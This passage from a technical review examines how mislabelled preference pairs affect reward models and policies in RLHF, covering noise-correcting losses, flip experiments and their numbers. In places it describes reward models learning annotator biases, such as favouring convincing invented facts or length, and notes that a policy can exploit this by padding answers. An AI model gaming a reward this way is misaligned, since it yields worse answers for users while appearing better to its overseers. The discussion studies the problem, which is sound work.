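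*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) tested whether a fixed labelling budget is better spent on more examples or on more labels per example. It compared models trained on 12,000 examples labelled once with models trained on 4,000 examples labelled three times, using several language tasks. Single labels gave better results for every task and every model. On detecting offensive language, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority votes. Spending a small part of the budget on relabelling the most suspicious-looking examples did about as well as single labels or slightly better, scoring 81.6 on the same task. The labels in these tasks are categories rather than preferences, but the trade-off between quantity and accuracy is the same.

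The calculation assumes that new pairs cost nothing to prepare. If they do have a cost, majority voting is the better use of money at 24.5% noise once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.3 times the price of a single label. That threshold is about 4 times at 10% noise and 0.7 times at 40%. For ordinary chat data, a language model can write two more responses for almost nothing, so collecting new pairs is better. Voting makes more sense when a specialist has to write each prompt or when no more prompts are available.

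Collecting several labels per example also makes sense when annotators differ greatly in reliability and nobody knows who the good ones are. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, simulated a workforce in which only about a fifth of annotators were reliable and the rest guessed. A standard algorithm that estimates annotators' reliability only from their agreement with one another did better with up to five labels per image than with one. They also prove that one label per example is best if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their experiments, one label remained best at much lower accuracy, but only because their own algorithm compared each annotator's labels with the model's predictions and gave unreliable annotators less weight.

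### When errors depend on the pair

Everything so far assumes that each pair has the same probability ε of a wrong label. If ε varies, the flip formula still works when applied separately to each kind of pair. Where ε is above one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is negative and most labels favour the worse response, so more data reinforces the wrong order in the reward model.

In a hypothetical dataset, 20% of the pairs include an answer with a convincing invented fact, and annotators wrongly prefer that answer 70% of the time. They mislabel 13.75% of the other pairs, so the overall noise rate is 25%. With unlimited data, a reward model that can recognize such answers will learn to prefer them in all of these pairs, which limits its true accuracy to 80%. If the noise rate were still 25% but the errors were random flips, true accuracy would approach 100%.

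The misled reward model is worse, but it would score higher on the usual test, which measures accuracy on held-out pairs labelled by the same annotators. It matches 83% of those labels because it has learned the annotators' bias, while the reward model trained on random flips matches 75%.

Im and Li suggest that their guarantee still holds if each pair has its own flip probability, with ε as the average. That is safe to assume only if the flip probability doesn't depend on the pair's content. In the example, a fifth of the pairs are ranked wrongly even though the average is a tolerable 25%.

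Labeling errors do much less damage when they depend only on how close two responses are in quality. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators do no better than chance when two responses are equally good and become more accurate as the gap widens. The error rate then never exceeds one half, and whenever two responses differ in quality, the better one is more likely to be labeled as preferred. They also prove that if the errors follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, a reward model built on fixed numerical representations of the responses converges to the true scores, up to a constant.

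They also calculate what share of labels would be correct if annotators' accuracy followed a logistic curve and the two responses' true scores were drawn at random from the same normal distribution. The result depends on the steepness of the curve multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores. Annotators get 67.5% of pairs right when this product is 1, and 84.3% when it is about 3.2. A noise rate of 32% may reflect similar responses rather than careless annotators. Choosing more varied responses would lower the noise rate as much as hiring more discerning annotators.

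Sun and colleagues also prove that if a reward model agrees closely enough with noisy labels, it must also agree with the true order. But the proof requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the labels. If annotators were right 84.3% of the time, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 84.3% of their labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover most of the datasets described so far.

Position bias also does no more harm than random label flips if the responses are shown in random order. The errors then affect good and bad responses alike, and Nishimori and colleagues show that they are equivalent to random flips at the average error rate. For example, an annotator who is always right when the better response comes first, and guesses when it comes second, has the same effect as one who flips 25% of labels at random.

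They treat an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's, regardless of quality, as a similar case. That comparison is less convincing, because a reward model can learn to reward GPT-4's style even when the order of the answers is shuffled.

### Losses that correct for flips

If the noise rate is known, a developer can build it into the training loss. Chowdhury and colleagues do so in robust DPO, and the same correction works for a separate reward model. Write L(label) for the ordinary loss on the label as recorded, and L(reversed) for the loss if the label were the other way round. The corrected loss is

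[(1 − ε) · L(label) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier bread example, the margin was 1.1, and the ordinary loss was 0.29 for the right label and 1.39 for the wrong one. With ε at 0.25, the corrected loss is −0.26 for the right label and 1.94 for the wrong one. Over three right labels and one wrong one, the corrected loss averages 0.29, which is the loss on clean data. The correction removes the bias, so a preference of 80% that appears in the labels as 65% comes out as 80% again.

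But dividing by 1 − 2ε also makes the loss more variable. The two possible values are now 2.2 apart instead of 1.1, and at 40% noise they would be 5.5 apart. This is why robust DPO still needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many samples, and why Khetan and colleagues describe the weights in this type of correction as unstable when ε is close to one half.

A simpler alternative is conservative DPO, which adds the two losses with weights 1 − ε and ε instead of subtracting one from the other. This is a form of label smoothing, which keeps a model from assigning too high a probability to any single label. It does not undo the flips, and it further shrinks the margin they already reduced. With ε at 0.25, it turns the observed 65% into 57.5%.

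Robust DPO needs an accurate estimate of the noise rate ε, and guessing too high is more dangerous than guessing too low. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 25%, a real preference of 80% appears in the data as 74%, and the correction inflates it to 98%. A real preference of 90% would become 114%. No margin can produce a probability above 100%, so training pushes the margin up without limit. If the true rate is 25% and the developer assumes 10%, the 80% preference comes out as 69%, which is still closer to the real value than the uncorrected 65%. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the rate is known, and suggest tuning ε by cross-validation in practice.

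Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need for ε with what they call a symmetric loss, one for which the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant K. Under random flips, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)L + ε(K − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + εK

Noise rescales a symmetric loss and adds a constant, so the reward model that was best on clean data is still best. The standard loss lacks this property, so it can produce the reversal between A and B described above. But a symmetric loss can't restore the information that the flips destroyed, and the argument fails if the flip rate ε varies with the content of the pair.

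Other methods treat some pairs as more likely to be mislabeled than others. *PORT* (2026) divides the robust versions of DPO into those that smooth labels, those that filter out suspect pairs and those that reweight them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives every pair its own flip probability. A small logistic model estimates this probability from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is and the margin between them. The method puts the estimate into the flip formula and fits the policy to the labels as recorded.

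The new method discounts surprising labels. Suppose the policy gives only a 5% chance to the response that the label favours. Ordinary DPO would give that pair a weight of 0.95. If the estimated flip probability is 25%, the new method reduces the weight to 0.09. At a flip probability of 50% the pair has no influence, and above 50% the method trains towards the opposite label. In principle, this can correct structured noise that more data makes worse.

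The flip probability is hard to estimate because different combinations of true preference and flip rate can produce the same labels. A response that wins 65% of the time may have a true preference of 80% with 25% of labels flipped, or a true preference of 65% with none flipped. It could also have a true preference of 20% with 75% flipped, in which case the other response is better. Xu and colleagues prove that their method finds the right policy if the flip model is accurate, and that the flip model converges quickly if the preference probabilities are already right. They don't prove that the flip model and the preference probabilities can be learned together from scratch.

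Most of their experiments used flips they had generated with a logistic model of the same general kind. On UltraFeedback without added flips, a one-billion-parameter model trained with their method ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for ordinary DPO. Its win rate against the starting model was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

A method that makes the wrong assumption about noise can do worse than one that makes no correction. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) trained simulated robots on preference labels whose errors depended on features of the behaviour shown. In most settings, a method with no protection against noise beat a leading noise-resistant one. Having experts relabel a random sample of pairs would show which kinds of pair are mislabelled more than half the time. No loss function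 can establish this from the original labels alone.

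## Reward model accuracy when labels are flipped on purpose

Several research teams have measured how much wrong labels hurt reward models by adding more of them. They flip the labels on a known share of the training pairs, train a reward model on the result, and test it on held-out pairs. In theory, accuracy should fall slowly at first and then steeply as the share of flipped labels approaches 50%, where the labels contain no information. The results broadly match this, although the usual way of reporting them makes the drop in accuracy at low flip rates look smaller than it is.

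### Accuracy at 30% flips

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest test. They used four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 pairs: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF (focused on safety) and LMSYS (votes by people comparing chatbots online). On each dataset, they trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that accuracy is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped, and called all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

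Their main evidence is the share of peak accuracy that each reward model kept at 30% flips, which ranged from 79% to 95%. But a reward model that guesses also keeps a large share of peak accuracy. If the peak is 70%, guessing gives 50%, or 71% of the peak. A fairer measure counts only the accuracy above chance. If the peak is P and the reward model keeps a fraction k of it, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains is

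(kP − 50) / (P − 50)

The paper doesn't print the peak accuracies, so the second figure in each cell below assumes a peak of 70%.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% / 60% | 95.0% / 83% | 94.9% / 82% | 92.6% / 74% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% / 65% | 95.4% / 84% | 95.4% / 84% | 94.4% / 80% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% / 26% | 93.3% / 77% | 94.6% / 81% | 84.9% / 47% |
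| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% / 74% | 93.6% / 78% | 92.4% / 73% | 90.7% / 67% |

On average, the reward models kept 92% of their peak accuracy but only about 71% of their accuracy above chance. The above-chance figure would be 78% if peak accuracy were assumed to be 80%. With a peak of 70%, the worst case, Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, would have fallen to about 55%. Calling the models "unaffected" is therefore too strong, but a loss of less than a third of above-chance accuracy is still small when 30% of the labels are reversed.

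Above-chance accuracy has another advantage. Random errors in the test labels shrink every reward model's measured above-chance accuracy by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate. The factor cancels when one model's above-chance accuracy is divided by another's, but it doesn't cancel in the share of peak accuracy.

By a rough theoretical estimate, flipping 30% of labels should lose as much information as discarding 84% of the pairs, since (1 − 2 × 0.3)² is 0.16. In separate runs without added flips, Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, depending on the model. If flips did no more harm than a smaller dataset, the four figures in the HH-RLHF column should be close to 95%, but all are lower, possibly because large models can memorize individual wrong labels, which the formula doesn't account for. The SafeRLHF results fit the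 estimate better. Each doubling of that dataset added 2.4 to 4.7 points, so losing 84% of it should lower accuracy by about 6 to 12 points. The observed losses are about 4 to 11 points if the peak was 70%.

The team also tested its reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Flipping labels made little difference on the ordinary chat and safety tasks until 40% were flipped. On the reasoning and harder chat tasks, most of the reward models did too poorly even without flipped labels for the comparison to mean much. As the noise rate rose, no dataset overtook one that had started ahead of it.

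Wu tested more flip rates on a single dataset, HH-RLHF, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. One reward model started from DeBERTa, an 86-million-parameter model designed to classify text, and the other from Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model that generates text. Wu trained both with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of labels flipped, using five random seeds at each rate for DeBERTa and three for Gemma.

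DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%. Labels flipped half the time are pure noise, so the 17.4-point drop is roughly the reward model's entire lead over chance. Its accuracy with clean labels was therefore about 67%. It kept 95% of its lead at 10% flips, 86% at 20% and 74% at 30%. The 74% figure is close to the 71% average in the table above and doesn't depend on an assumed peak.

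A developer who measured only accuracy would probably miss the effect of 10% flips, because with 8,552 test pairs the 95% margin of error on one accuracy figure is about one percentage point either way. Comparing two reward models on each test pair is more sensitive. Wu found that such a test detected 10% flips in 64% of comparisons and 20% flips in all of them. But the test requires a reward model trained on clean labels, and a developer who had clean labels would train on those instead of the flipped ones.

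### A replaced label is not a flipped label

Some experiments replace labels at random instead of flipping them, which makes about half as many labels wrong at the same stated rate. A random choice between two labels matches the original about half the time, so replacing 50% of labels flips only about 25% of them.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that record how much better one response is than the other. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, these run from −3 to +3, with zero for a tie. The method splits the possible differences between two responses' reward scores into seven bands, one for each label, and learns the boundaries together with the scores. To test it, the team replaced between 25% and 100% of the labels with random draws from the seven values and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each version of the dataset.

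If a label favours response A, a randomly drawn replacement has a three in seven chance of favouring A, a three in seven chance of favouring B, and a one in seven chance of being a tie. Replacing 25% of such labels therefore reverses 10.7% of them and turns 3.6% into ties. A tie favours neither response, so it can reasonably count as half a flip, which makes the equivalent flip rate again half the replacement rate.

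| Labels replaced | Reversed | Turned into ties | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy | Share of lead over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 100% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 89% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 25% | 75.7% | 75% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 65% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 50% | 53.2% | 9% |

After conversion, the losses look much like those in the flip experiments. Without the conversion, this method would appear far more tolerant of noise than an ordinary reward model, because it keeps three quarters of its lead when half the labels are random. The conversion is approximate, since a random draw can also turn a strong preference into a weak one without changing its direction.

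The paper's main text describes performance at 25% replacement as matching the clean baseline, but its table shows a drop of 3.9 points on RewardBench. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the scores are nearly the same, at 65.4% and 65.5%. Accuracy there falls to 62.9% at 50% replacement and 59.7% at 75%.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning tasks fell from 80.4% to 61.9% as replacement increased to 50%, then rose to 72.4% at 75%. The added noise is unlikely to explain that rise. Safety accuracy was steadier, falling from 89.7% to 87.8% at 50% replacement.

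Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving labels up or down by one step. Even when they moved every label, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, slightly above the figure for clean labels. They describe this as strong robustness to systematic calibration errors. However, a one-step move can at most turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, so none of the labels flipped from one response to the other. The result suggests that annotators needn't agree on whether a response is "better" or "much better", as long as they agree on which response it is.

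### What changes before accuracy does

When labels are flipped, a reward model's confidence falls well before its accuracy falls much. Shen and colleagues found that as more labels were flipped, the predicted probability that the winning response was better moved towards 50% on every dataset and with every model. Accuracy dropped little because few predictions fell below 50%.

Flipping labels lowered the reward models' calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, the error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The original model was overconfident, and the flips happened to offset that. But a model that assigns 50% to every comparison is perfectly calibrated, so a lower calibration error is not a reason to add noise.

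Predictions moved towards 50% faster on HH-RLHF and LMSYS than on the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more errors from the start. They also found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are usually much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair. This could also explain the result for HH-RLHF, because pairs of similar responses would have small reward margins even with perfect labels.

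Wu found that the average margin on test pairs fell to half its clean value at 16.3% flips for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The flip formula predicts that small margins halve at 25% flips and large ones halve earlier. Under the formula, a margin that halves at 16.3% must start at about 2.7, which is a predicted preference of 94%. A reward model with 67% accuracy should be far less confident than that on average. So DeBERTa's margins shrank faster than the formula predicts, and Gemma's shrank more slowly than it predicts for a margin of any size. The formula describes a reward model that fits unlimited data perfectly, but these models were trained for one pass over a finite dataset.

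Wu attributes the difference between the two models to size and suggests that larger reward models may tolerate more corruption. Size may be the reason, but the models also differ in architecture and learning rate. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost more accuracy than the two smaller models on all four datasets.

A reward model's rankings can also change much more than its accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the version trained on clean labels, although its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. The flips may not account for all of these differences, because two training runs on identical labels would probably disagree on some pairs too. With 30% of labels flipped, the rankings differed on 20.4% of pairs.

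Some of the change was a growing preference for long responses. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at 10% flips and 0.29 at 30%. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model can presumably learn to favour it even when the labels are too noisy for it to learn anything subtler. If so, noisy labels both weaken a reward model's preferences and shift them towards whatever is easiest to learn, and a policy can exploit that shift by padding its answers.

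Wu goes further and describes a model trained on pure noise as ordering responses by length. Wu bases this on a rank correlation of 0.39 at 50% flips. The clean figure of 0.16 is instead a correlation of the scores themselves, and by that measure the correlation at 50% flips is 0.15. Even a rank correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the ordering unexplained. Labels flipped half the time also contain no information about length, so any preference for length must come from the starting model or from chance during training.

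### Close pairs and clear pairs

Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, so it matters whether those mistakes do more harm than others. Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest reward margins or those with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed what both reward models had learned, while flipping the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's rankings differed from those of the version trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were flipped and 23% when the clear pairs were.

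Theory predicts the opposite. Suppose annotators prefer one response 55% of the time in a close pair and 90% of the time in a clear one. Reversing all the labels changes these rates to 45% and 10%. A reward model is barely better than chance on close pairs anyway, so learning them backwards should lower its accuracy only slightly.

Wu argues that close pairs drive more of the reward model's learning, which is true when the labels are correct. The size of each training update depends on the probability that the reward model gives to the response labelled as worse, which is 47.5% at a margin of 0.1 and under 5% at a margin of 3. Reversing the labels changes these figures to 52.5% and over 95%, so flipping clear pairs should do more damage. An accidental swap of the two conditions would roughly explain the results. The finding needs independent replication before anyone plans a labelling budget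 around it.

Other experiments suggest that close pairs carry little information. Sun and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and ranked them with a gold reward model. Reward models trained on pairs of the two middle-ranked responses often failed to pick out better answers, while those trained on pairs of the best and worst responses worked well. The researchers also found that two responses drawn at random were, on average, about as close in quality as the deliberately similar ones. Ordinary data collection may therefore produce many pairs that are hard to label and of little use once labelled.

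Comparing responses to different prompts gave better results than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt responses were similar. The quality gap is usually wider between responses to different prompts, so a simulated annotator makes fewer mistakes. It is unclear whether people can sensibly compare such responses, for example a good poem and a mediocre tax answer.

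Similarity in wording is a less useful guide for choosing training pairs than similarity in quality. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on pairs whose responses differed clearly in content and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The selected pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

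Aouad and colleagues tested how noise of this kind affects the benefit of extra data. Without noise, their policies' gain in reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When they drew the labels at random with the Bradley-Terry probability and changed nothing else, the results still followed this trend, but slightly less closely. Their theory predicts the same trend under noise only once there are enough comparisons, and they suspect that more data would have shown it more clearly.

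### Picking responses with a noisy reward model

Wu also ran a best-of-N test, because accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't show how well a reward model chooses among many responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The reward model trained on unflipped labels served as the gold model. Choosing with a reward model trained on clean labels raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%.

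Every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave higher scores to the responses it selected as N rose. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. It is unavoidable because the highest of 64 scores is almost always above their average, whatever the scores measure. A rising proxy score under best-of-N is therefore not evidence that a reward model works.

The main weakness is the gold model. It learned from the same HH-RLHF labels as the models it judged, so it shares their errors and their fondness for length. A reward model could score well in this test only by agreeing with the clean version, and if it had somehow learned better judgement, the test would have marked it down. The gain was also small to begin with. Taken as a Bradley-Terry margin, 0.335 means a 58% chance of preferring the chosen response to a typical one. And the complete failure at 50% flips was bound to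 happen, since no information remained in the labels. The results at 10% to 30% are more relevant to real datasets, but with only 200 prompts they are less certain. (Policies trained with PPO or DPO on flipped labels are a separate matter, because training can exploit a reward model's faults in ways that picking from 64 samples cannot.)

Sun and colleagues avoided the shared-label problem by using existing open-source reward models as gold models. A simulated annotator labelled 40,000 pairs, choosing the better response with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the gold scores. Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 raised the error rate from 5% to 38%. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts, and measured the gain in gold score. They repeated this for six language models and both the helpful and harmless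 parts of HH-RLHF.

The study compared two ways of training a reward model. The standard Bradley-Terry objective trains the model on the difference between the two scores in a pair. The alternative splits up the pair and trains an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response alone, whether it won or lost. The classifier's log-odds of winning serve as the score. This discards some information, because a good response that lost to an excellent one is labeled only as a loser.

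The Bradley-Terry objective gave better results than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the classifiers' results worsened less and became the better of the two. This held when both methods used the same neural network design, so the advantage wasn't due only to a different kind of model. Most human-labelled datasets probably have error rates above 10%, which would favour the classifiers. However, these reward models were small networks that took fixed numerical summaries of each response as input. Most developers retrain the whole language model, which may change how the methods rank.

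The experiment also suggests that cleaning labels improves accuracy more when a reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry objective, because label errors do more damage under that objective. A developer who can't afford better labels may recover some of the lost accuracy by changing the objective.

### Reading the curves backwards

These experiments measure how much accuracy falls as noise is added, but a developer usually wants to know how much it would improve if noise were reduced, for example from 25% to 10%. The simplest estimate is the difference in accuracy between those two noise rates on each curve. On Wu's curve, the accuracy loss is about 3.5 points at 25% flips and 0.9 at 10%, so the estimated gain is about 2.6 points. The results from Afsharrad and colleagues, after conversion to flip rates, give gains of about 5.5 points on RewardBench and 2.6 on RM-Bench.

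These estimates treat the original labels as perfect. If a dataset already has a noise rate of ε and an experimenter flips a share p at random, the total noise rate becomes

ε + p(1 − 2ε)

If 25% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong to begin with, the low end of the earlier estimates, adding 10% flips brings the total to 30%, and adding 25% brings it to 37.5%. The estimate of 2.6 points is therefore for reducing label errors from 37.5% to 30%. A reduction from 25% to 10% would fall to the left of zero on the chart, and flip experiments on this dataset can't measure it because they only add errors.

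Cutting label noise from 25% to 10% raises the factor 1 − 2ε from 0.5 to 0.8, an increase of 60%. On Wu's curve, going from 18.75% added flips to none increased the factor by the same proportion and raised accuracy by about 2.3 points. If equal proportional increases bring similar gains beyond the measured curve, cutting noise to 10% might also add about 2.3 points.

The gain can also be estimated from data scaling. By the theory's measure of information, reducing noise from 25% to 10% is like having 2.56 times as many labels, or about 1.4 doublings. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate by Stiennon and colleagues that each doubling of the Reddit summary data added 1.1 points of accuracy. At that rate, the noise reduction would add 1.5 points. At the rate measured for SafeRLHF, it would add 3 to 6 points. Several rough methods put the gain in the low single digits.

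If 25% of the HH-RLHF test labels are also wrong, only half of any real improvement appears in the measured accuracy, so the measured gain of 2.3 points would mean a true gain of 4.6 points.

All of these estimates assume that the existing errors are random, like the added ones. Random flips weaken everything a reward model learns from its labels, including the annotators' shared mistakes, but they don't show what correcting those mistakes would do. In the earlier example of convincing invented facts, annotators preferred the wrong answer 70% of the time. After 25% of the labels are flipped at random, 60% of the labels still favour the wrong answer. The reward model still learns the wrong order, but on a test set labelled by the same annotators, its flip curve could look as flat as that of a reward model trained on excellent data.

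## Policies trained on deliberately flipped labels

A reward model can lose a quarter of its accuracy above chance and still rank most pairs correctly, but the harm to a policy trained against it may be larger or smaller than the drop in accuracy suggests. Several teams have measured this harm by training policies on flipped labels and evaluating their outputs. Win rates fell by anywhere from two or three points to more than twenty-five, and some of this variation seems to come from how far each training method lets the policy move from its starting point.

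### DPO at noise rates up to 50%

Gao and colleagues at Google tested the widest range of noise rates, making between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They started with a 770-million-parameter policy that they had already fine-tuned on example answers. It wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the team grouped at random into four pairs, and an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. After introducing the errors, the team trained the policy on the labels with DPO and counted how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the starting model. They did this for Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, with five to ten random seeds per setting.

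Win rates fell slowly at first, by less than 10 points for every ten points of noise added below 30%. Above 40% noise, the same increase lowered them by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the policy still beat its starting point more than half the time, but at 50%, where the labels are random, training made it worse.

The 30-point drop highlighted in the paper's abstract occurs only at noise rates that few datasets reach. Even the highest estimate for HH-RLHF, 37%, is below that range. The paper's noise settings give a rough idea of where real data fall on the curve. If the gold model's scores are treated as Bradley-Terry scores, labels drawn with the resulting probabilities would be wrong about 21% of the time for summaries and 29% for dialogue. Annotator agreement implied 17% and 25% for the same two datasets. The curve implies that cutting noise from 25% to 10% would raise the win rate against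 the starting model by less than 15 points.

The KL penalty alone would bend the curve in this way. When random flips strike a share ε of otherwise perfect labels, the learned margin between the better and worse response is log[(1 − ε)/ε]. The ideal policy then multiplies its odds of giving the better response by

((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β)

Gao and colleagues set β to 0.5, which squares the odds ratio. If the starting model is equally likely to write either of two responses, the trained policy writes the better one 98.8% of the time at 10% noise, 94.1% at 20%, 84.5% at 30%, 69.2% at 40% and 50% at 50%. The successive drops are about 5, 10, 15 and 19 points. This example assumes unlimited data, but the decline accelerates as it does in the measured curve.

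The team tried a larger β because stronger regularization is a common defence against bad data, even though shrunken margins are a reason to use a smaller one. The larger β generally didn't help, and it made some of the summarization results worse. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did significant harm.

The study also compared three kinds of noise. The first flipped labels at random. The second drew labels with Bradley-Terry probabilities from rescaled gold scores, so most errors fell on pairs with similar scores. The third added a random amount to each response's gold score before comparing the two. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate, so the researchers concluded that the rate matters rather than the type.

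The experiment behind that conclusion can't show what happens when annotators consistently favour the worse response, as in the earlier example of convincing invented facts. Under all three methods, correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of pair at any noise rate below 50%. The third method is also nearly the same as the second, because each response appeared in only one pair, so both concentrate errors on close pairs.

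Theory predicts a modest difference between random flips and errors on close pairs. If the gaps in gold score follow a normal distribution, labels with 40% close-pair errors should carry about as much signal as labels with 34% random flips. Five to ten runs may have been too few to detect a difference of that size.

### Best-of-N and the need for noise in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) flipped labels for a different reason in *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator that uses language models to simulate human annotators so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. Their first simulated annotator, GPT-4 with a single prompt, agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but it still gave misleading results about training.

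When the team trained reward models on human labels and optimized harder against them, the policies' win rates rose and then fell even as their reward scores kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization. With GPT-4's labels, the win rate never fell. A researcher relying on GPT-4's labels would have concluded that best-of-1,024 was much better than PPO, which the human data contradict.

The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was too consistent, so they replaced it with a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from three OpenAI models and various prompts, and flipped 25% of the pool's labels. To choose that figure, they trained reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels flipped and used each to select the best of N responses from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Simulated judges compared the selected responses with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

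The lowest flip rate at which the win rate began to fall as N grew was 25%, and more flips generally made the decline worse. Flips also reduced the gain in Wu's best-of-N test. In AlpacaFarm, raising N beyond a certain point lowered quality. Varying the annotators without flipping labels did not have this effect. Flipping a single GPT-4 annotator's labels did, though less strongly than combining varied annotators with flips.

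The flips made the simulated annotators less consistent than real ones. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others on the same pair. The figure was 35% for people, 10% for GPT-4, 26% for the simulated pool without flips and 43% with them. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, these figures imply that each person is wrong about 27% of the time, and each annotator in the simulated pool 20% without flips and 35% with them. Flipping about 12% of the pool's labels would then have matched the human error rate.

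Training on human labels led to overoptimization, but flipping 17.5% of labels did not. Random inconsistency may therefore be only part of the reason that reward models trained on human labels fail when policies are optimized against them. Mistakes that people share could be another part, although the calculation is too rough to establish this.

The team also trained policies with PPO on three sets of labels and had people compare the results with Davinci003's responses. The win rate was 43% with labels from the pool with flips, 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 annotator and 55% with human labels, compared with 44% for the starting model. Flips aren't the only cause of the seven-point gap between the pool and the single annotator, because the pool also included models weaker than GPT-4.

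Human labels were much less consistent than GPT-4's but produced the better policy, so greater consistency does not necessarily mean higher quality. The labelers and the judges were both crowdworkers, so the human labels probably reflected the judges' preferences more closely than GPT-4's did, and training could average out much of the inconsistency. The human run also used a KL penalty ten times as strong as the one in the simulated runs, which may have contributed.

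### PPO against a clean and a noisy reward model

The largest reported harm comes from a small experiment in an appendix to *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes training two reward models that filter each other's data, but this experiment used two ordinary reward models with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained one on labels without added errors and the other on labels of which 30% had been flipped at random. They then trained a policy against each with PPO and tracked its quality using a third reward model, from the open-source project OpenAssistant, as the gold model.

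The gold score rose throughout training with the clean reward model but declined in the later stages with the noisy one. On prompts from HH-RLHF's helpfulness set, the policy trained with the clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the policy trained with the noisy one.

Those percentages add up to 123%, so the two policies can't have been compared with each other. The appendix doesn't specify what each was compared with. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4 compares each policy's responses to 300 prompts with what the researchers call SFT targets, apparently the output of the fine-tuned starting model. Winning 223 and 146 of 300 comparisons would give these two percentages. If ties were counted separately, as in the paper's main results, the noisy policy may still have won more often than it lost.

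The 74.3% is also hard to reconcile with the main results, in which a PPO policy trained against an ordinary reward model, with no added flips, won 32% of helpfulness comparisons, tied 43% and lost 25%. The comparison in the appendix must have used a different opponent, a different way of counting or different training data. The gap of 25.6 points is more informative than either percentage, because the two policies presumably faced the same opponent. It is too large to result from the choice of 300 prompts, but the paper describes only one run of each kind.

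The policy trained with the noisy reward model also moved further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. In theory it should have moved less, because flipped labels shrink reward margins. This may be because many versions of PPO rescale rewards to a standard spread, which would restore the shrunken margins but also enlarge the reward model's mistakes. The reward model may also have memorized some of the wrong labels, since the team's standard recipe goes through the data twice.

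The decline came late in training, so stopping earlier would have avoided some of the harm. But the noisy reward model's scores probably would not have shown when to stop.

### Two tests from 2026

Flipped labels can considerably harm a policy even when it is trained without a separate reward model. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with a fixed set of reference answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 32.1% with the original labels and 25.1% with 20% of them flipped at random.

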